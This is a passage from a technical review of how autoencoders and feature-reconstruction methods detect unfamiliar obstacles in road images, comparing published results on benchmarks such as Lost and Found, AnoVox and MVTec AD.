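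Chen and colleagues also tested SSIM as a training objective and novelty score. Their autoencoder received a saliency mask, which marks the pixels that most influenced a network trained to steer, instead of the camera image. After training on masks from real streets, its reconstructions had an average SSIM of about 0.7 for new street images and almost 0 for images from the indoor track, and it flagged all 500 track images. Mean squared error separated the two groups less clearly and, unlike SSIM, failed to separate noisy street images from clean ones.

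This test changed the training objective and the score together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. It also included no unfamiliar objects on familiar streets. The masks would be a problem there, because an object that the steering network ignores would be missing from the mask the autoencoder receives.

### The limit set by perfect copying

No measure of difference can detect an object that the autoencoder has copied exactly. If x̂ = x, then φₗ(x̂) = φₗ(x) at every layer, so every term in the sum is zero and d(x, x̂) = 0 for any choice of features, layers or weights. SSIM is also 1, because the images are identical. A perceptual distance can reveal errors that the pixel average hides, but only if the reconstruction contains errors.

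Habib and colleagues came close to this limit on dashcam images, where their network reconstructed novel objects with only slight distortion. They expected that passing the input and the reconstruction through the same encoder would bring out the abnormal features, but neither the resulting score nor the original one worked.

A perceptual distance can also be small between two different images if training has made the feature network insensitive to their differences. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that such distances "inherit the invariances of their networks and training datasets". This can be useful when the aim is to compare content and spatial structure, with less weight on colour and texture, as in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* by Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021). But colour can be the main evidence that an object is new, as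 it was for the yellow cars in the work of Mosin and colleagues. With a feature network insensitive to paint colour, that evidence would be lost, and detection would depend on errors in the car's reconstructed shape.

### Training with the distance or only scoring with it

An engineer can use a perceptual distance as a test score, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged, or as a training loss, which changes what the autoencoder learns to draw. A pixel loss penalizes blurred edges only slightly, but a perceptual loss penalizes them heavily, so the network learns to draw crisp edges. If it learns this for edges in general, it will also draw a new object more crisply, and the perceptual score of that object will fall.

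Sharper output on normal images can outweigh this. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) used an autoencoder to find faulty images in games. Training with SSIM plus a small penalty on the squared error gave visibly better reconstructions and better detection than training with either alone, even though the score was always a squared pixel difference. However, game images differ greatly from camera footage, and the faults included missing textures and similar rendering errors, not unknown objects.

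The closest published comparison of the two scores on one autoencoder is *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025), which comes from the German railways. The paper trains a variational autoencoder that also classifies images, using a squared-error loss in some versions and an LPIPS loss in others. On standard datasets of small images, LPIPS as the score gave good detection even when the model was trained with squared error, while squared error as the score was generally worse. The paper omits the figures for the squared-error score, so the size of the gain is unknown.

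Training with LPIPS improved detection further. The versions trained with squared error blurred both familiar and unfamiliar images, while the output of those trained with LPIPS differed more between the two. In these tests, the perceptual loss did not sharpen the novel images enough to hide them. The complete method did poorly on ImageNet, a collection of larger and much more varied photographs. Its AUROC was 0.801 on the easier of two ImageNet tests, against 0.980 for a method that compares features with their nearest neighbours in the training data. Orglmeister and colleagues describe ImageNet as a special case and suspect that its images are too complex to reconstruct well, a difficulty that road frames share.

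Their railway test avoided it by using small crops. The crops came from an object detector that looked for people and trains in video from a commuter train's camera. The 5,001 novel crops showed scenery that the detector had mistaken for one or the other. A combination of LPIPS and the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.888, among the best of the methods tested. The autoencoder often reconstructed background as something like a person and stations as something like a train, errors that a feature comparison can detect. But the test could not include unknown obstacles that the detector overlooked, because only detections became crops.

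Jiang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison on outdoor scenes, but their edited images came from a diffusion model, and their feature version also averaged the differences within segments. No published test appears to score one ordinary autoencoder on unseen road objects both with and without feature comparison.

The two measures are still used together. *Infer3D* (2026), a method for building 3D models from pictures, detects unfamiliar inputs from the mean squared error and LPIPS of its first reconstruction. It sets the threshold with five familiar and five unfamiliar objects, so someone has to collect a few novel examples first.

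### Comparing classes instead of pixels

Rausch and colleagues compare the outputs of the classifier that the autoencoder monitors. The classifier receives both the original image and the reconstruction, and assigns a class only when its probability is at least 99%. The detector accepts the image as known if both versions get the same class and raises an alarm if the classes differ. Rausch and colleagues call the result of this comparison a semantic error. The comparison could catch a 3 that the autoencoder has redrawn as an 8, even if only a few pixels have changed.

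They tested this on the task described earlier, with the digits 2, 3 and 5 missing from the training set. They changed the autoencoder before changing the score. Their rule is that the code should have at least log₂ n numbers and at most n, where n is the number of known classes, so seven digits need three to seven numbers. Cutting the code from 50 numbers to 7 helped, but the detector still did no better than the classifier alone, which treats any image without a confident class as novel. Adding larger layers on either side of the code helped much more.

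The table shows the results for 100 images of unknown digits and 100 of known ones.

| Detector | Unknown digits missed | Known digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 14 | 3 |
| Original autoencoder, pixel error | 83 | close to 0 |
| Best new autoencoder, pixel error | 8 | 8 |
| Best new autoencoder, semantic error | 0 | 20 |

Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, which cut the misses from 83 to 8 while still using the pixel error. Replacing it with the semantic error removed the last 8. With only 100 test images, a true miss rate of up to about 3% could still produce no misses. The semantic version also caught all 100 letters, 69 of which the classifier alone had accepted as digits.

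But the method also raised a false alarm for one in five known digits. Rausch and colleagues argue that false alarms are less critical for safety than misses. That is true of a single image, but at 30 frames a second the same rate would give six false alarms a second, and a car can't brake for all of them.

All these tests used digits and letters, and Rausch and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real traffic images. Road frames add a problem that single digits don't have, because the monitored network might label a crate as road. If the autoencoder then copies or erases the crate, the network can label the reconstruction as road too, and the matching outputs raise no alarm. The score also fails when the autoencoder copies an image perfectly, since identical images always get the same class.

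### Redrawing the road from a segmentation

Another way to use a perceptual distance is to compare the image with a reconstruction built from something that contains little of an object's appearance. One option is the label map from a segmentation network, which records only a class for each pixel and so omits details such as the colour of a crate or the print on its side. With 20 classes, a label holds at most 4.3 bits, compared with 24 for an ordinary colour pixel. If the segmentation network labels the crate as road, the map is the same as for empty road, and a decoder that receives only the map has to draw asphalt.

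Di Biase and colleagues describe three outcomes when a segmentation network is given an image with an unknown object. The network may label the whole object as something familiar, such as labeling a bird as a person. It may split the object among several labels, as when a dog becomes part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Or it may merge the object with its background, as with boxes on a street. In the second case, the decoder cannot redraw the object properly from the mixed labels, so the differences between the image and its reconstruction are hard to interpret.

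The same lack of detail affects familiar objects. A label map records that there is a car but not that it is red, so the decoder may make it blue, and a pixel comparison would then flag an ordinary car. For this reason, *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* trains a discrepancy network to find the meaningful differences. Bogdoll and colleagues say that even a perceptual loss would be high almost everywhere in such an image, and so would be of little use. Di Biase and colleagues compute one, but they pass it to a trained network along with other evidence.

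*Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka, 2020), a paper from Toyota, addresses fallen objects on Japanese roads, where the authorities counted about 340,000 obstacles in 2018. Its encoder is a segmentation network with fixed weights. As a compromise, the decoder receives the activations from just before the network assigns labels, instead of the finished label map. These activations carry more information and improve the reconstruction of ordinary scenes. They could also carry more of an unknown object, although the encoder is never trained to preserve appearance.

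The method then multiplies the perceptual difference between the input and the reconstruction at each pixel by the entropy of the segmentation network's class probabilities. The perceptual difference is summed over five layers of the VGG19 classifier. The entropy is high when the predicted label is uncertain. It is 0.69 for two equally likely classes and 0.056 when road has a probability of 99% and another class has 1%.

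Multiplying the perceptual difference by the segmentation network's entropy suppresses places where only one of them is high, such as a badly drawn building with a clear label. It can also suppress an obstacle. The border between a tree and the sky, with a difference of 2 and two equally likely labels, scores 1.4. A crate with a difference of 10 scores only 0.56 if the network is 99% sure that it is road. Di Biase and colleagues point out that segmentation networks are often this confident about unknown objects, especially when they merge the objects with the street.

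A final step divides the image into small regions and raises the score of those with a lot of road nearby. The table gives the AUROC on Lost and Found.

| Method | Road area only | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Without the final step | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Compressive highway network | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The final step made no difference within the road area, so its large effect on the whole scene came from suppressing the background. It also removes some correct detections, such as a warning sign on an emergency vehicle parked at the roadside in one image. Ohgushi and colleagues say the method has difficulty with any obstacle that is not on the road.

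They also tested each of the two multiplied quantities alone. The AUROC was 0.94 with entropy and 0.92 with the perceptual difference, compared with 0.96 for both. Reconstructing the image therefore added only 0.02 to what the segmentation network already provided. The low resolution of VGG19's deeper layers blurred the difference map. Ohgushi and colleagues did not try a pixel error in place of the perceptual difference, so they did not measure the benefit of comparing features either.

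On 200 highway images with real and artificial obstacles, the method had an F-measure (which combines precision and recall, here over all pixels) of 0.452, compared with 0.197 for a segmentation network trained on 300 images of obstacles. The score of 0.452 is good for a method whose networks had never trained on an obstacle, although Ohgushi and colleagues used the same 300 images to set its threshold. The method was slow, however. Reconstructing an image took only 0.07 seconds, but computing the entropy and the perceptual difference took about 1.05 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 100 km/h travels 29 metres in that time.

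### The same method on other roads

*Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka, 2024), a later Toyota study, tested the method more widely. It compared the method with other detectors on Lost and Found, on 100 images selected from that dataset for the Fishyscapes benchmark, and on Road Anomaly, which has 60 photographs of animals, rocks and other objects on varied roads. The study's own method trains a segmentation network to estimate whether each pixel belongs to an object of any kind, then flags pixels that do but fit no known class. It involves no reconstruction. The table gives the average precision.

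| Method | Lost and Found | Fishyscapes | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation entropy alone | 0.396 | 0.079 | 0.171 |
| Ohgushi and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.061 | 0.203 |
| Di Biase and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.481 | 0.355 |
| Noguchi and colleagues | 0.815 | 0.259 | 0.484 |

Ohgushi and colleagues' method beat plain entropy on two of the three sets, but the two methods used different segmentation networks, so the perceptual difference may not be the reason. On Fishyscapes, its average precision was only 0.061 despite an AUROC of 0.908. For Lost and Found, Noguchi and colleagues counted only the road and the obstacles on it, so false alarms in the background didn't affect the score. This probably explains much of the gap between Fishyscapes and Lost and Found.

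Di Biase and colleagues' detector did much better, but they also trained it on objects that have no class in Cityscapes, as examples of the unknown. When Noguchi and colleagues added the same kind of examples to their training, their average precision rose to 0.877 on Lost and Found, 0.490 on Fishyscapes and 0.491 on Road Anomaly. These scores beat Di Biase and colleagues' on all three datasets, and the method doesn't redraw any images.

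## Reconstructing the features of a pretrained network

A perceptual distance compares the camera image with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so it is zero if the reconstruction is perfect. Feature reconstruction rebuilds the features of a pretrained network instead of the image. The pretrained network, usually trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, turns the camera image into a feature vector at each of many locations. Its weights stay frozen while a decoder learns to rebuild those vectors from a restricted code, using only images of normal road.

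The novelty score at each location is the mismatch between the original feature vector f and the rebuilt one f̂. Most methods measure it by angle:

M = 1 − (f · f̂) / (‖f‖ ‖f̂‖)

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, so it avoids the problem Zhou found, where novel images had low errors because their features were small.

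The pixel detector missed the black tyre because the tyre looked like a shadow. Suppose a pretrained network describes each location with three numbers, for darkness, straight edges and round shapes. A shadow gets (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and the tyre gets (0.9, 0.3, 0.8). If the decoder has learned to rebuild only road and returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for both, the anomaly score, measured as cosine distance, is 0.006 for the shadow and 0.19 for the tyre, about 30 times higher. If the decoder instead returns (0.9, 0.3, 0.8) for the tyre, the tyre's score is zero. Detection therefore requires the frozen network to give the object features that the road lacks, and the decoder to fail to rebuild them.

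### Reverse distillation

Deng and Li (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, describe RD4AD, a widely used design that adapts distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher. In earlier detectors, both networks received the image, and a student trained only on normal images was expected to produce different features from its teacher's when given an anomaly. Deng and Li argue that two similar networks given the same image sometimes produce similar features even then. Their student receives only a compressed code computed from the teacher's features, and it reconstructs those features in order from the most abstract to the most detailed.

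The teacher is a frozen network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, and its features come from three depths. If its weights could change, training could end in a trivial solution, such as identical features for every image, which any decoder could match. A trainable bottleneck shrinks the feature maps to a common size, joins them and compresses the result. The student reconstructs all three sets of features from the compressed features, and the detector adds up the maps of how far they differ from the teacher's. The image's score is the highest value in the combined map, so a large background does not reduce the effect of a small object. The design has no skip connections, because they would leak information about the anomaly to the student.

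On the industrial photographs of MVTec AD, with a separate model for each product, RD4AD had an AUROC of 0.985. When Deng and Li used a block of the pretrained network as the bottleneck instead of training one, the AUROC was 0.960. Using mismatches in only the earliest features gave 0.901, while using only the middle features gave 0.975. The lower score for the earliest features fits the shared-parts explanation, since normal and abnormal images share most of their colours, edges and textures.

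### How Dinomaly keeps its decoder from copying

In *Dinomaly*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) aimed to cover many product categories with a single model. That is closer to what a road camera needs, since its normal images range from tunnels to city streets. Dinomaly uses a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into small patches, computes a feature vector for each and combines information across patches through a step called attention. The encoder is frozen, and an eight-layer decoder reconstructs the features of the encoder's eight middle layers.

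The bottleneck between them is again no smaller than the image. An input of 392 by 392 pixels gives 784 patches. With the standard vector length of 768, the code has 602,112 numbers, while the colour image has 460,992. Dinomaly therefore relies on other ways to prevent copying.

One is dropout, which sets a random 20% of the bottleneck values to zero during training (40% for the most varied dataset). The decoder still has to reconstruct the complete normal features, so it learns to compensate for the missing values. The effect resembles training on artificial anomalies without having to design them.

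Dinomaly's decoder also uses linear attention instead of the ordinary softmax attention. In both, each patch has a query, which the network compares with the keys of all patches to decide how much information to take from each. Softmax attention can give nearly all the weight to the patch itself, and so pass its features straight through. Linear attention spreads the weight more evenly because it replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Suppose a patch has a query of 2 and a key of 2, while nine other patches have keys of 0. Softmax attention gives 86% of the weight to the patch itself, while linear attention gives it 25% and divides the rest among the other nine.

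Dinomaly also loosens the training target by having the decoder match the sum of the four shallower encoder layers and the sum of the four deeper ones, rather than each layer separately. This leaves the decoder freer to differ from the encoder on unfamiliar content. The best-reconstructed locations, up to 90% of the total, have only a tenth of their usual influence on training, so the decoder is trained less on what it already reconstructs well.

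The table shows the image AUROC on MVTec AD and on VisA, the other collection of product photographs, when Guo and colleagues added each change alone.

| Version | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| Dropout only | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| Linear attention only | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Grouped layers only | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Reduced influence of easy locations only | 0.990 | 0.969 |
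| All four | 0.996 | 0.987 |

Dropout helped most. Linear attention had almost no effect by itself, and neither linear attention nor grouping the layers had much effect by itself on MVTec AD. Guo and colleagues say that grouping makes reconstruction too easy without added noise. The scores on MVTec AD are also so close to 1 that they leave little room to compare methods.

### Eight methods on simulated roads

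In *AD4AD* (2026), Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues tested both methods, along with six others that use pretrained features, on road scenes from AnoVox, a benchmark generated with the CARLA simulator. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) formally defines normality and provides training data that fit the definition. The benchmark's anomalies include unfamiliar objects placed at critical points on the road and sudden braking, but this test used only the objects. The data comprised 1,850 frames from ten scenes, and about 14.8% of the frames contained anomalies. The models trained only on normal frames.

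The table shows the results with DeiT-Small, a compact vision transformer, as the frozen network.

| Method | Basis of the score | Image AUROC | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | Rebuilt features | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| RD4AD | Rebuilt features | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| STFPM | Student and teacher that both see the image | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| CFA | Distance to stored features, after adaptation | 0.72 | 0.47 |
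| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance at each location | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| PatchCore | Distance to the nearest stored features | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| FastFlow | Probability under a learned distribution | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| SuperSimpleNet | Training on artificial anomalies in the features | 0.58 | 0.01 |

Dinomaly and RD4AD both reconstruct features of the same frozen network, but Dinomaly's pixel average precision was almost four times as high. The design of the decoder and bottleneck therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one change. Methods can also score well without reconstruction. CFA with a larger convolutional network had the highest pixel average precision in the benchmark, 0.68.

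PatchCore ranked abnormal frames above normal ones almost perfectly, but its map of where the anomaly was had an average precision of only 0.02, or 0.09 with the larger network. An image-level test counts an abnormal frame as a success even if the highest score falls on a tree beside the road. A car also needs the location, because an object in its lane requires a different response from one on the verge.

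Genilotti and colleagues attribute PatchCore's poor maps to its memory, which stores features without their positions in the image. PaDiM, which models each location separately, produced much better maps, as expected if this explanation is right. The abnormal frames may also have differed from the normal ones in something besides the object, such as the scenery, and PatchCore may have detected that difference. With only ten scenes, the image scores cannot rule this out.

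Dinomaly's own maps failed in two recurring situations. The first was objects that covered very few pixels, such as small or distant ones, which it tended to miss. For example, if the system shrinks a camera image from 1,920 to 392 pixels wide, a crate 20 pixels across becomes about 4 pixels across. The crate then fills only a sixteenth of a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so most of that patch's feature vector describes asphalt. The second was curved roads, where Genilotti and colleagues attribute the wrong anomaly map in their example to perspective distortion.

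With the even smaller DeiT-Tiny, Dinomaly kept its pixel average precision of 0.66, used 37.6 MB of memory and took 19 milliseconds per image on an Intel i5 computer, which is fast enough for a camera. Genilotti and colleagues think this robustness reflects features learned without labels, but the standard DeiT networks learned from labelled photographs. In Guo and colleagues' tests on MVTec AD, Dinomaly had an AUROC of 0.982 with such a network and 0.996 with its usual encoder, so the road benchmark may understate how well Dinomaly can perform.

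Genilotti and colleagues say it is well established that autoencoders tend to rebuild anomalies, but their benchmark doesn't include a pixel autoencoder. Their results therefore don't measure how much detection improves when the target changes from pixels to features. They also chose the threshold for each F1 score that gave the best result on the test set, so Dinomaly's image F1 of 0.94 is probably higher than it would be with a threshold fixed in advance. Simulated roads may also be easier than real ones, as they were for Kratz's autoencoder.

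### The identity shortcut in feature space

*Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Luo, Yao and Yu, 2026) reports that a decoder can take the shortcut of copying its input whether it reconstructs features or pixels. In an ordinary transformer, the features of a defect resemble themselves more than anything else in the image, so attention gives them most of the weight and the defect is reconstructed. The paper's method transfers normal features from the input onto those of a fixed template image, which has no defects for the abnormal features to match. A road seen from a moving car has no obvious template, unlike a centred bottle or screw.

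In *ShortcutBreaker*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the shortcut on Real-IAD, a dataset of 30 kinds of product, each photographed from five angles. Without a restrictive bottleneck, the training error fell almost to zero. The average anomaly score was 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for abnormal ones, so the decoder rebuilt both about equally well.

Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026), in *Statistical Non-Linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, blame the squared error for copying. Most pretrained features are close to zero, but a few are very large, and the squared error pushes the network hardest to reproduce those. They pass the original and reconstructed features through a sigmoid before comparing them. With the steepness set to 1, reconstructing a feature of 6 as 4 gives a loss of 0.0002 instead of 4. However, the squared error cannot be the only cause, because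 Tang and colleagues trained with a loss based on angles and still found copying. On a road, the large features in normal images might belong to rare but harmless things, and the sigmoid would give the network less practice in reconstructing them.

### A narrower code and a decoder that cannot copy itself

Tang and colleagues' own method, ShortcutBreaker, narrows the feature vector at every location. If f compresses d numbers to k and g expands them again, copying every possible input would require

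J_g · J_f = I

The matrices J_f and J_g describe how the outputs of f and g respond to small changes in their inputs. As with linear layers, this is impossible when k is smaller than d. The proof now covers nonlinear networks, but it still doesn't show that the code loses the features of a particular crate.

Each compression step divides the length of the vector by four, so one step reduces 768 numbers to 192 and two reduce them to 48. Tang and colleagues also add dropout and use a separate bottleneck for each half of the decoder. The decoder replaces attention with a learned filter that combines information from all locations, which amounts to a very large convolution whose weights stay the same for every image. Tang and colleagues set the filter's central weight to zero because it would let a location copy itself, and they randomly drop some of the other weights during training.

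They tested the parts on Real-IAD:

| Version | Image AUROC | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feature decoder | 0.847 | 0.327 |
| New filter only | 0.853 | 0.335 |
| New bottleneck only | 0.887 | 0.407 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.466 |

The bottleneck accounted for most of the gain, and the filter helped much more once the bottleneck was in place. In a separate comparison, with a bottleneck only before the first half of the decoder, the AUROC was 0.885 with Dinomaly's dropout bottleneck and 0.902 with the new one. The new bottleneck widened the margin between normal and abnormal images by raising the scores of normal images moderately and those of abnormal images substantially. Tang and colleagues tested only on industrial or medical images. A narrow code could harm the reconstruction of a lane marking more than that of a screw that looks much the same in every photograph.

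### Choosing which variation to remove

*BoRAD* argues that "compression alone does not remove shortcuts". Training rewards a code that can rebuild normal images, but never specifies what the code should reject. If the simplest such code describes edges and surfaces in general, it can be short and still encode a new object, as the two-number code in the toy example encoded the crate. Compressing further may also make the network confuse one kind of normal image with another.

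BoRAD therefore separates two kinds of variation in the code. If Z is the code and P identifies the nearest of several learned normal patterns, or prototypes, the total variance is

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | P)] + Var(E[Z | P])

The first term is the average variation around each prototype, and the second is the variation between prototypes. In the earlier one-number code, highways lie near −5 and tunnels near 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 26, of which 1 is within the groups and 25 is between them. Shrinking the whole code would pull highways and tunnels closer together. BoRAD is designed to reduce the variance within groups and keep the variance between them, so that the code still separates normal scenes but has less capacity for unusual detail.

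During training, the network receives two altered versions of each image. One loss term makes it predict the local features of one version from the other, with the prototypes guiding both. This reduces variation around the prototypes. Another term compares summaries of the whole image, measured relative to the prototypes, to keep different categories apart. The prototypes aren't needed after training, so the detector, unlike MemAE, doesn't look anything up. It processed 117 images a second on a consumer graphics card.

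On MVTec AD, the complete method raised the image AUROC from 0.982 to 0.991 and the pixel average precision from 0.539 to 0.560. Measuring the summaries from the ordinary origin instead of the prototypes reduced the pixel average precision to 0.544. Removing any other single part reduced it to between 0.551 and 0.555. These smaller drops are hard to interpret because the complete method's result had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs.

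A more direct test measured how closely the decoder copied abnormal features. With BoRAD, this figure fell from 0.914 to 0.887, while the separation between abnormal and normal pixels rose from 0.073 to 0.104. Some copying remained, and the paper warns that subtle anomalies close to the normal patterns may still go undetected.

The tests covered only industrial products. BoRAD learns separate prototypes for each position in the image, which suits products photographed in a fixed pose. In video from a moving car, the same position can show asphalt in one frame and a guard rail in the next, so the prototypes for that position would have to cover both.

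### Objects the pretrained network already knows

A frozen network trained on ImageNet has been trained on labelled photographs of crates and car wheels, even if the road data contain neither. These objects should still be detectable, because the frozen network only supplies the target and the decoder was trained only on normal roads. The ImageNet training may even help, because a network that learned to recognise wheels is likely to give a tyre features that distinguish it from a shadow.

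Deng and Li's tests on CIFAR-10 support this. With one class at a time treated as normal, RD4AD had an average AUROC of 0.865, although ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles like those in all ten classes. A detector can therefore flag objects like those its frozen network was trained on, but RD4AD still misranked about one in seven pairs of normal and anomalous images on average. Gong and colleagues' plain pixel autoencoder reached only 0.571 in the same kind of test. The two networks differed in much more than what they reconstructed, so the gap is only a rough indication of what pretrained features add.

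The opposite case may be more dangerous. If the frozen network gives an object nearly the same features as asphalt, a decoder that rebuilds asphalt well will rebuild the object's features too. This might happen with a flat grey panel. *AD4AD* doesn't break down its results by type of object, so it cannot show whether familiar objects were easier to detect than unfamiliar ones.

Guo and colleagues limit Dinomaly to damage or structural changes in an otherwise normal object, such as a spoiled cable, and exclude cases where the whole image shows a different class. A crate on a road falls between the two because the scene is normal but one part of it belongs to a new class. Dinomaly's image score on AnoVox suggests it can handle such cases, at least in simulation.

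An object can also be normal in some road scenes and abnormal in others. A decoder trained on both city streets and highways learns to rebuild pedestrians, so it may also rebuild one standing on a highway. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this by subtracting a summary of the whole image from every patch's features before the decoder rebuilds them. Suppose a pedestrian's features are (0.2, 0.9), and the summary is (0.1, 0.7) for a city street and (0.8, 0.1) for a highway. The decoder's target is then (0.1, 0.2) in the city and (−0.6, 0.8) on the highway, so learning to rebuild pedestrians in the city helps it less on the highway.

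Adding this step to Dinomaly's other changes raised the image AUROC on VisA from 0.982 to 0.989. The paper also tested how well the complete system detected abnormal events in real drone footage of seven places, including a highway and a crossroads. Dinomaly2 had an AUROC of 0.848 and RD4AD 0.683. This test did not include a version without the subtraction, so the subtraction's contribution there is unknown. Both scores are well below Dinomaly's and RD4AD's on AnoVox, though abnormal events seen from a drone differ from a crate seen through a windscreen.
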